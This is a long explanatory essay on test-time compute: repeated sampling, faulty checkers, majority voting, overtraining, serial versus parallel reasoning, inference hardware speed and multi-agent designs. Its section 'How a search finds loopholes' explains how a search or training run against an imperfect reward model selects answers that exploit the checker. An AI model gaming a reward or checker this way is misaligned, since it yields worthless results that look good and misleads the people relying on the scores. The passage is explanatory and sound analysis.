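Several samples from a cheap model can solve more problems for less money than one sample from an expensive model. Brown and colleagues tested this on software faults, giving each model the same tools. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent of the faults for a total of $10.80. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

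Whether a smaller or larger model does better with the same compute depends on how hard the problems are. With equal compute, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) had higher coverage than the one with 70 billion on both sets of word problems and on Lean proofs. The larger model was almost always better on programming contests. This fits the earlier evidence from running AlphaEvolve with a cheap model.

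Developers who expect to draw many samples from a model could plan for that when they train it. The widely used Chinchilla rule, from 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, showed how repeated sampling changes the best ratio.

A smaller model takes less compute to run, so it can generate more samples on the same compute budget. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 70 samples of the same length from a 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also needs less compute for each token of training text, so the developer can train it on far more text. Training beyond the Chinchilla amount is called overtraining. Overtraining wastes compute if each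 model gets only one attempt, but it can be worthwhile if the smaller model gets 70.

Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas for this trade-off to 106 models that varied in size and length of training. One formula predicted the model's average error and the other predicted coverage. Under both, the best models were much smaller and more overtrained than those that follow the Chinchilla rule. The team then trained such models, which outperformed Chinchilla-style models with the same training and sampling budgets. The advantage remained after further training on examples of the tasks.

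All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple enough for them to attempt. The measure was again coverage, which assumes a perfect checker. The result is good evidence that a developer should consider training and sampling together. It doesn't show that many small models could replace a large one on problems the small models can't solve at all.

Training and sampling can also substitute for each other in larger models. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to score 70 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. That is about 14 times as many, although he describes the exchange as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Either figure is close to the factor of about 15 that Jones found in Hex. The exchange has limits, because Ruiloba Portilla also found that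 models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

In December 2024 OpenAI had a preview version of its reasoning model o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two amounts of compute. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model solved 75.7 per cent of the puzzles at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5 per cent at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle.

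The larger run used about 172 times the compute and roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. In the worked example with an exponent of 0.3, halving the unsolved share took ten times the compute. The comparison isn't exact, because o3 had to settle on an answer, while coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. The time per puzzle rose much less than the compute, from just over one minute to about 14, because the work ran largely in parallel.

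That purchase now looks like very poor value, because a better model has since scored higher for almost 9,000 times less money. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, and ARC Prize had to estimate o3's price from those of other models, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

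The comparison leaves out the cost of training the better model, which a developer can spread over everyone who uses it. It also treats sampling and training as alternatives, although samples can become training data. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes it much cheaper to generate large numbers of worked solutions to train the next model. He found circumstantial evidence that the conditions for such a feedback loop exist, but public data can't show whether developers are running one or how much they gain from it.

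## How much is lost when the right answer must be recognised?

Even if one of a thousand attempts is right, someone still has to pick it out. If a system always submits one of its own candidates, then

final accuracy = coverage × conversion

where conversion is the chance of choosing a right candidate when there is at least one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, used this identity to find where systems lose answers. In one of their tests, a model called GLM-5 wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems. At least one program was right for 88 of the problems, but GLM-5 submitted a right one for only 55. Its coverage was 88 per cent, its conversion was 62.5 per cent, and the product is 55 per cent.

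### A checker that is wrong once in a thousand

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at a problem is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Ten million attempts then produce about 1,000 right answers and nearly ten million wrong ones. The checker accepts all the right answers and about 10,000 of the wrong ones, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A hundred million attempts produce ten times as many accepted answers of each kind, so the share stays at 9 per cent.

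If *p* is the chance that one attempt is right and *f* is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. A system that stops at the first accepted answer needs about 900 attempts on average. With extra processors, it reaches that answer sooner, but the answer is still wrong ten times out of eleven.

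The same checker does almost no harm when right answers are common. If one attempt in ten is right, more than 99 per cent of accepted answers are right. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated faulty checkers on 1,319 school maths problems that a small model could usually solve. Even when the checker accepted 8 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 15 per cent of right ones, the share of problems solved levelled off at 94.4 per cent, compared with 98 to 99 per cent with a perfect checker.

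Large searches are most useful when right answers are rare, which is also when they need the best checkers. To reach answers ten times rarer without accepting a larger share of wrong ones, a system needs a checker that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

### When another attempt does harm

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two collections of short programming tasks, using models that are now long out of date. Each task's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs worked. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down, so 2.5 became 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

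A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. If 85 per cent of a weak model's accepted programs work, and a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it however many attempts it makes. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

More attempts can also make the results worse. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues built a simplified model of this, using values they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58 per cent of tasks as easy and the rest as hard. The language model solves easy tasks on 87 per cent of attempts and hard ones on 13 per cent. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

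With these values, 84 per cent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 58 per cent of those accepted on the second and 42 per cent of those accepted on the third. If an undetected faulty program does as much harm as a working one does good, stopping after two attempts is best, even if compute is free. A single attempt yields a working program for 56 per cent of tasks and an undetected faulty one for 11 per cent. Unlimited attempts raise these figures to 72 and 28 per cent, respectively.

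In the experiments, when the harm from a faulty program was set at four times the benefit of a working one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. But most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and for some families of models the share of faulty programs rose much more slowly, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

Using a stronger model doesn't remove the need for a better checker. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models more often produce wrong answers that pass a fixed check. This is compatible with the earlier result if stronger models make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to detect. A developer therefore needs to remeasure a checker's error rate for each new model. This need not take much compute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairings of a solving model with a checking model and found that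 a single round of checking was enough to predict how much repeated attempts would help.

### Why a vote soon settles

When no test or proof assistant is available, a system can return its most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) explained in *When More Sampling Hurts* that more attempts soon stop helping, because each answer's share of the attempts settles at the model's chance of giving that answer. The system then returns the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

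Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost always pick the common wrong answer, even though about 300 of the attempts are right. If no wrong answer came up more than 10 per cent of the time, the same vote would almost always be right.

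Bay and Yearick tested this on a published record of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, reached 88 per cent. Choosing the most common answer gave the right one on 45 per cent of problems after about 64 attempts and hardly improved after that, so voting converted about half of the coverage into correct final answers. On a typical problem, the answers were as concentrated as if the model had been choosing among only about thirteen, and a few dozen attempts were usually enough to show which was most common. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20 per cent of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes depended on the wrong answers being scattered.

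The number of samples can also exaggerate how much information they contain. Ten members of one household tell a pollster less about a town than ten strangers do, because people who live together tend to have similar views. If ρ is the correlation between any two of *n* samples, then for estimating an average they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent samples. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand samples are worth about 9.9 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than ten.

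Attempts at the same problem are correlated in this sense because they share its difficulty. In Brown and colleagues' data, the correlation, ρ, was about 0.4 to 0.6. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore measure a model's average score about as precisely as single attempts at two different problems. This limits what repeated attempts add to the measurement, but the ten-thousandth attempt can still be the first right one.

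The formula also applies to panels of judges. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine different judge models made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes. Adding judges can also make a panel more likely to accept a wrong answer. If each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a particular misleading proof, a majority of 101 judges will accept it about 98 per cent of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that this can happen when model judges share blind spots.

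### One budget for every problem

Some of the compute in these experiments is wasted because every problem gets the same number of attempts. In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the number of attempts, up to 128, that gave the best average score on a whole test set, and compared it with the smallest number at which each problem reached its own best accuracy. If nine problems need 4 attempts each and one needs 100, and all ten get 100, the average problem needs only about 14 of the attempts it gets.

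The team tried four models, seven test sets and three ways of choosing an answer, including a perfect checker. In 78 of the 84 combinations, the average problem needed less than half of the shared budget. Results on a few hard problems kept improving with more attempts, which raised the budget for all the rest. Some of this waste is hard to avoid, because a tester can't know in advance which problems are hopeless and which need one more attempt.

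A system can still make a useful guess at how many attempts a problem needs before it starts answering. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor to do this from the model's internal state. This made sampling three to six times more efficient on average, with almost the same accuracy. Such a saving can be made only once, and if returns are logarithmic, even a sixfold gain in efficiency brings less improvement than another tenfold increase in compute.

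### Five cheap models with every call charged

Using a model to choose an answer also costs money, which most studies leave out. Yang and colleagues counted the cost of every call in their benchmark, SELF-POT. They gave five low-cost models 350 tasks: 60 maths problems, 100 programming problems, 160 jobs in simulated everyday apps and 30 command-line tasks. The models could use up to four times the token allowance of a single answer.

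In one programming test, each model wrote three programs per problem, then read all three and picked one. Across five models and 100 problems, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Single attempts had produced 419 correct submissions, so the extra work seemed to have lowered the success rate by 8.6 percentage points.

Most of this loss came from missing choices rather than poor judgement. In 64 of the 81 cases where a right program was available but the model didn't submit it, there was no valid choice, which the rules counted as a failure. Yang and colleagues went back to the saved programs and added a safeguard that submits the first non-empty program if the judge returns nothing usable. That produced 437 right submissions and turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, without using more compute.

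Leaving out the judge worked better still. Contest problems come with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs. Submitting the program that matched the most examples, or the earliest one in a tie, gave a right submission for 453 of the 457 sets that contained a right program, a conversion rate of 99 per cent. It also cost 12 to 49 per cent less, depending on the model. In the 98 sets that mixed right and wrong programs, this method selected a right one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the safeguard.

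The team devised these comparisons after the main experiment and applied them to saved programs, so they aren't new trials. But choosing by public examples succeeded in 77 cases where the original judge had failed, and never failed where the judge had succeeded, which is very unlikely to be luck.

Maths problems have no public examples. The judge with the safeguard chose a right answer in 186 of 292 sets of three answers, and voting did so in 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting was 12 to 21 per cent cheaper.

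The team also had Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each task once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the cheap models overall.

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best method | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Everyday apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command line (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

In programming, Opus lost six problems because it used a software library that the grading system lacked. With the library installed, Opus matched Flash's score of 99, but Flash cost about half as much and needed no extra attempts.

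In maths, getting three answers from DeepSeek's Flash and having a judge choose one cost $0.18 per problem at the peak price, while Opus cost $0.10 and solved five more of the 60 problems. At the off-peak price, Flash would be slightly cheaper than Opus but would still solve five fewer. Even a perfect judge wouldn't have matched Opus's score, because Flash's three answers included a right one for only 54 problems.

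The app tasks don't allow this kind of sampling, because an agent's actions change the environment. For example, it can't send three versions of an email and keep the best. The models instead compared written plans before acting, which lowered the average success rate by more than four points. Much of the drop came from failures to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans would help a model that could do it reliably.

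### How a search finds loopholes

A reward model scores each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it, and its scores only approximate what people want. The approximation needn't be harmful. In the factory example, a checker whose ratings correlated at only 0.5 with the true savings still picked better plans from larger batches.

That calculation assumed that the checker's errors followed a bell curve. Loopholes are a different kind of error. Suppose the checker rates the factory's plans perfectly, except that one plan in 100,000 is worthless but worded in a way that earns the highest possible score. Best-of-*N* then gives these results:

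| Plans sampled | Chance that none has the loophole | Average saving from the chosen plan |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.9% | £125,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | £131,000 |
| 10,000 | 90% | £125,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | £53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | £7 |

The chosen plan's score keeps rising down the table, while its real value peaks and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and others of how optimising against an imperfect reward model can worsen true performance, and warn that a model trained with a faulty checker may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Training selects plans that exploit the checker and also makes them more common, so the collapse can come after far fewer samples.

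One remedy is to rely less on the checker's score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the model's probability of giving an answer by the checker's score raised to a power. A higher power gives the score more influence. If the checker scores a wrong answer 10 per cent too high, a power of 1 gives that answer 1.1 times the weight it should have, and a power of 10 gives it about 2.6 times. A lower power limits the damage from such errors but also makes less use of the checker when it is right.

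### Can checkers keep up?

Developers can improve checkers too, and extra compute may help. Suppose each new test catches half of the wrong programs that passed the earlier ones. Ten tests then let through about one wrong program in 1,000, and twenty let through about one in a million. If one attempt in 10,000 is right, going from ten tests to twenty raises the share of accepted programs that work from 9 per cent to 99 per cent. Doubling the number of tests would therefore offset a thousandfold drop in how often attempts are right.

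This calculation fails if the tests all miss the same errors. If one wrong program in 10,000 fails only on inputs that nobody thought to test, at most half of the accepted programs work, however many similar tests a developer adds. Better kinds of test can catch some of these errors. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a way to generate more demanding tests for programming problems. Training with these tests improved a model overall, whereas an older set of tests made it worse.

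Most studies of best-of-*N* assume an accurate checker, which *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) says rarely exists in practice. Formal mathematics comes closest to having one, because a proof assistant should never accept an invalid proof, and if it fails to accept a valid one, the system can keep trying. The main remaining risk is that someone has translated the problem into formal language wrongly, so the system proves the wrong statement.

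Programming has good checkers when people can say exactly what a program should do. It is harder to test whether a program is easy to maintain or will do what the customer wants next year. In engineering, a simulator can compare thousands of bridge designs overnight. Engineers can trust it for designs similar to the real bridges they have tested it against, but a wide search tends to favour unusual designs, where the simulator's errors may be larger. They can build and test physical models of the best few designs, but this takes weeks and they cannot do it for every candidate.

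Strategy is harder to check. A retailer can try a new price in twenty shops for a month, but it may take ten years to find out whether buying a rival was wise. A government choosing a pension policy for the next forty years can't try each option and compare the results. Historical cases are few and differ in many ways. A judge model can rate how convincing each plan sounds, but a search through a million plans may then find the most convincing one instead of the best one.

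A superintelligence might judge such plans far better than any person could, but drawing more samples wouldn't by itself give it that judgement.

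## Which problems need steps in sequence, however many processors there are?

More samples can't replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Extra processors shorten only the part of a job that can be split among them, and the rest sets a minimum time for the whole job.

Suppose an animation studio needs 100 hours to make a short film on one computer. Preparing the scenes takes five of those hours and has to be done one step at a time. Drawing the frames takes the other 95, and any number of computers can share that work. Ten computers finish the film in 14.5 hours and a thousand in just over five. A million would still need five hours, so the studio can never make the film more than 20 times faster than with one computer.

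The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. If *s* is the serial share of the work and *N* is the number of processors, Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*.

| Processors | 50% serial | 5% serial | 0.1% serial |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 91 |
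| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 999 |

Even when 99.9 per cent of the work is parallel, a thousand processors are only 500 times faster than one.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, replied in 1988 that people with larger machines take on larger problems. A studio with a thousand computers might keep its 100-hour schedule and draw a far more detailed film. It would still spend five hours on preparation, but its computers would do 95,000 computer-hours of drawing in the other 95 hours. One computer would need 95,005 hours to make the same film, so the speed-up is about 950. Gustafson's formula for the speed-up is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *N*, where *s* is the serial share of the time on the large machine and *N* is the number of processors.

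The two formulas agree about any particular job. Preparation is only about 0.005 per cent of the work on the detailed film, and Amdahl's law with that figure also gives a speedup of 950. Amdahl asked how soon a fixed job could finish, while Gustafson asked how much work would fit into a fixed time.

Gustafson's result is about the amount of work, which can grow much faster than its value, as it did with the factory owner's plans. The serial part may also grow with the problem. If a weather model divides the air into boxes half as wide, long and tall, it has eight times as many boxes, which more processors can share. It usually also needs time steps half as long, so it has to run twice as many steps in sequence.

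### Wide problems and deep problems

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to machine learning. They argued that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and simulating physical systems, requires more serial computation, not only more parallel computation. Engineers usually report a model's compute as one total, which doesn't show how much of it is serial.

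Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between "wide" and "deep" problems. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles (wide) may take as much total work as one hard puzzle (deep), but only the stack gets done faster when more people share it.

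A problem is inherently serial only if no efficient method has a short chain of steps. Some problems seem serial until someone finds a better method. For example, one person would add up a million numbers one at a time, but half a million people could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple switches, and its depth is the longest chain of switches from input to answer. For an input of size *n*, a problem belongs to the class TC if a circuit can solve it under two conditions:

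- the number of switches grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³;
- the depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*.

For a million inputs, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400, and a circuit 400 layers deep is still far shallower than a chain of a million steps. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, and it includes every problem in TC. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it isn't.

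The limit on the number of switches matters because a wide enough shallow circuit can solve almost anything by storing the answer for every possible input. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, that would take more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Rule 110 is one of Liu and colleagues' candidates for an inherently serial problem. It starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight short rules set the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell above and its two neighbours. This system can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut to the millionth row would also be a shortcut for many other problems. Liu and colleagues give a physical example on the paper's companion web page. A formula can predict where one ball bouncing in a box will be after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision depends on earlier ones, and the obvious way to predict the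 result is to work through them in order.

Nobody has proved that such shortcuts don't exist. The argument depends on P containing problems outside TC, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but none has proved. If the two classes were the same, every problem in P would have a fast parallel method, and the hypothesis would be unsupported.

### Why models write out their reasoning

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. Earlier proofs, which Liu and colleagues build on, place a single pass in TC⁰, the part of TC whose circuits keep the same depth however large the input is. A pass stays in TC⁰ even with wider layers.

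Writing out its reasoning lets a model do more steps in sequence, because it reads each token it has written before it produces the next. Asked for the thousandth row of Rule 110, a model with 100 layers can write out the first 999 rows, working out each row from the one before in easy steps. If it answers immediately, it can use only those 100 layers in sequence, whether it is asked for the thousandth row or the ten-thousandth. If it writes 10,000 tokens, it can run up to a million layers in sequence. This gives it a chance to solve problems that need many sequential steps, but it may still reason badly.

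Taking more steps in sequence doesn't always add useful depth. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if each step uses a network in TC⁰, the whole process usually can't solve problems outside TC⁰. After a certain number of steps, further ones hardly change the result, so a fixed number gives nearly the same result as infinitely many. The proof doesn't cover data whose complexity grows with the size of the problem.

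Running samples in parallel doesn't make any one chain of reasoning longer. If a problem needs a chain of 50,000 tokens and each attempt stops at 10,000, every one of a million attempts will be too short. One of them might guess the answer, but a random guess at a 20-digit number is right only about once in 10^20 attempts.

### Where the theory stops

Liu and colleagues limit their argument to the worst cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that people meet in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. Predicting the position of every air molecule in a room requires working through a long chain of collisions, but an engineer who only wants the temperature can ignore individual molecules. Much of machine learning consists of finding shortcuts like this, so the number of sequential steps a problem seems to need can shrink as methods improve.

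The hypothesis also applies mainly to problems in P. In harder problems, the number of possibilities grows exponentially, and Liu and colleagues accept that this matters more than the number of sequential steps. Sudoku is one of these harder problems if the grid can be any size, because that version is NP-complete. A computer can also work on a hard puzzle by guessing a digit and following up each guess on a different processor, so Sudoku is a less purely serial example than it looks.

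The argument from parallel search is most persuasive for cap sets and the search for new proofs, which resemble this harder group, so the theory doesn't refute it. The theory does identify other work, such as long simulations and derivations, that extra processors can't speed up in the same way.

The historical evidence for the hypothesis is also mixed. Liu and colleagues count AlphaGo's tree search as serial planning and cite its success as support. But tree search divides fairly well among processors, as the Stockfish tests showed. Search made these programs stronger, but that alone doesn't show that the extra work had to be serial.

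### Serial compute is never worse per operation

One processor can always simulate many by carrying out the first operation for each of them in turn, then the second for each, and so on. It gets the same results with the same total number of operations. A group of processors can't always divide up one processor's work, because a step can't begin before the result it needs is ready. So for the same number of operations, and with enough memory to keep track of them, the best serial method is at least as good as the best parallel one.

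Parallel compute can still reduce elapsed time, though sometimes it takes many more operations. Suppose one of a million successive versions of a program introduced a fault, and testing a version takes an hour. One computer can test the middle version, discard half of the candidates, and repeat, which finds the fault in 20 tests and 20 hours. A group of 999 computers can test evenly spaced versions in the first hour, which leaves a thousand candidates, and test those in the second. The group finds the fault ten times sooner but runs about 1,998 tests instead of 20.

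Returns here are roughly logarithmic even when measured by time. Returns were linear in the earlier examples because the result of one attempt didn't help with the others, as when trying codes on a bicycle lock. Most research falls between these two cases.

Parallel operations can also be cheaper than faster ones. In February 2026 Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. It cost six times as much per token, according to the prices for very long inputs that the software developer Simon Willison reported. At those prices, six ordinary attempts cost the same as one fast one.

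### Longer reasoning against more samples

The comparison per operation assumes that the serial method makes good use of what it has learned, which language models don't always do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested this on 456 programming contest problems, using a model they had trained to correct its own work. A single attempt used about 60,000 tokens and solved about 34 per cent of the problems.

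In the serial version, the model wrote a program and then judged it eight times. If any verdict was negative, it rewrote the program using one of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
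| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Serial revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Serial revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel threads, 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

Serial revision did better at every budget the team compared, but its lead at 160,000 tokens was only about 18 problems. Serial revision then levelled off at around 55 per cent. Adding parallel threads raised the result by another six percentage points but used about 15 times as many tokens.

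Some of the parallel method's disadvantage came from choosing badly among its programs. In a separate test with eight attempts per problem, the submitted program was correct for about 48 per cent of problems, while at least one of the eight was correct for about 54 per cent. A better checker would narrow the gap between parallel and serial methods without changing how the model reasons.

Longer reasoning had logarithmic returns too. As training went on, the model wrote more tokens per attempt, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Each point came from a different stage of training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of length. It suggests only that serial compute starts with a better rate of return, not that it escapes diminishing returns.

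Without special training, models often waste the extra steps. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of building on earlier answers, with three models and three sets of maths problems and games. Within the first four rounds, an average of 53.8 per cent of runs reached what they call an attractor, a group of similar answers that the method is unlikely to leave.

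Getting stuck is harmless only if the answer is right, and often it was wrong. Among pairs of runs by the same model on the same question that both ended in attractors, 15.4 per cent had one run stuck among wrong answers while the other had found a group that included a right one. Serial methods that used only the strongest model, GPT OSS 120B, did not consistently solve more problems than 60 independent attempts.

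The remedy was to switch between models at random. Adding two weaker models made runs less likely to get stuck, and on average the runs found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than a parallel baseline with the same number of attempts. But switching also led runs away from right answers, so the final answer was often worse. A more careful schedule, which balanced the variety of several models against the reliability of the strongest, raised the final accuracy of one method by at least 2.2 points.

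The results weaken the case for letting a model think longer, since the improvement came from a change of method, not more compute. They also weaken the claim that parallel sampling sets the limit on what a model can reach. Rance and colleagues gave the models no outside feedback and didn't test frontier models, which may recover from mistakes better.

### How much of a long chain is really serial?

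A model can also write out work in sequence that could have been done in parallel. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. The model tried one combination after another until it reached 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9, but a different processor could have tried each one.

The team divided the steps that can run in parallel into those that work on different parts of a problem, all of which the answer needs, and those that try alternatives, only one of which has to succeed. On a hundred problems from Humanity's Last Exam, trying alternatives made up 65.5 per cent of DeepSeek-V4's parallelisable steps, compared with 58.1 per cent on a set of maths problems that the team treated as easier. The share was higher on the exam for all nine models.

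This supports the view that hard thinking contains a lot of search, so the length of a model's reasoning overstates how many steps the problem requires in sequence. But the gain was modest when the team trained a small model to start parallel branches. On the six hardest problems of a 2024 maths contest, the model wrote 50,300 tokens on average, with 29,000 in the longest chain. The total was 1.7 times as long as that chain, and the measured time fell by a factor of about 1.5.

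If the remaining chain were serial, even unlimited processors could not make this model more than 1.7 times faster. A better-trained model might find more work to run in parallel, so this is a limit on the model rather than on the problems themselves. But the longest chain was 2.3 times longer on the hardest problems than on the easiest. Harder problems had more of both parallel and serial work, in about the same proportion.

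### How fast can one model think?

Faster hardware would speed up even a chain of steps that has to run in sequence. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, do the arithmetic, and exchange results, layer after layer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates the time each of these takes. Splitting a layer among more chips reduces the reading and arithmetic for each chip, but adds messages between them. Every message takes a minimum time, however little data it carries. On one common type of machine, a standard exchange among the chips takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte.

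These delays limit how much speed developers can gain by adding chips. Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, estimated that a cluster of then-current chips could produce a token from a large model in about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second. Using the chips less efficiently could increase this speed, but the delay of one or two microseconds for each of the 160 consecutive multiplications in his example would still cap it at roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tokens a second.

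Companies have since built hardware specifically for speed. In August 2026, Cerebras announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for one of OpenAI's leading models on its chips, in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). It put this at 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens a second for that model. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported much higher speeds for a small model, Gemma 4 31B, on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system.

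| Model | Tokens a second | Time to write 10 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 (implied) | 68 | 41 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fastest service | 750 | 3.7 hours |
| Gemma 4 31B, outside test | 3,431 | 49 minutes |
| Gemma 4 31B, Nvidia's own figure | 10,996 | 15 minutes |

The outside test sent one request at a time to a private system, which favours speed. The Groq chips keep the model in very fast memory on the chip, but each holds only about 500 megabytes. Gemma needs about 62 chips, and a very large model would need more than a thousand. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia hadn't shown how the system performs at that size.

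Speeds have risen far above the 10 tokens a second that developers considered adequate a few years ago, but the rise overstates the progress in chips, because that figure was based on how fast people read rather than on what the hardware could do. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on Gwern's website, argues that the technology of 2025 was still far from physical limits, and that with enough money and engineering a model might write a large program in milliseconds. A message between two Groq chips takes 350 billionths of a second, long enough for light to travel about 100 metres, so there does seem to be room for improvement.

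Serial speed is unlikely to grow as fast as the number of processors. In Epoch AI's model, the speed of a single stream of tokens rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. A developer can double the number of streams by buying twice as many chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts 3.4 million chips of just two recent Nvidia types at the end of 2025, whereas Steinhardt's calculation split one model among at most about 2,000 chips. The remaining chips can run more copies of the model but can't speed up the first one.

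Better software can also raise the speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which can double the speed without lowering quality. This works because many tokens are easy to predict, so part of the chain doesn't have to run in sequence. Smaller models are faster too, since speed falls with the square root of a model's size. If researchers can train a model a quarter of the size to reason equally well, it will produce each token in about half the time on the same chips.

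## Do agents that share their findings do better than independent attempts?

Agents can work through a chain of reasoning faster if each one starts from what the others have found, although extra processors still can't skip the steps. Suppose a problem has three stages, and an attempt at any stage succeeds one time in 100. An agent that has to get all three right in one go succeeds once in a million attempts, so a hundred agents working alone need about 10,000 rounds on average. If the agents share each success and all continue from it, they finish in about five rounds.

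The ceiling on the best of *N* doesn't apply here, because once one agent has solved the first stage, the others try something different. This only works if someone recognises that the stage is complete. The example also doesn't show that a group uses compute more efficiently than one agent. The hundred agents finish much sooner, but they make about 470 attempts between them, while a single agent that saves its own progress needs about 300.

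### Three ways to organise a group

Developers usually organise agents in one of three ways. Suppose they want to know who sits on the boards of seventy technology companies. In the simplest design, every agent tries to answer the whole question alone, and a vote or a checker selects one answer. In the second, a lead agent gives ten companies to each of seven subagents and combines their lists. In the third, which researchers often call debate, the agents answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

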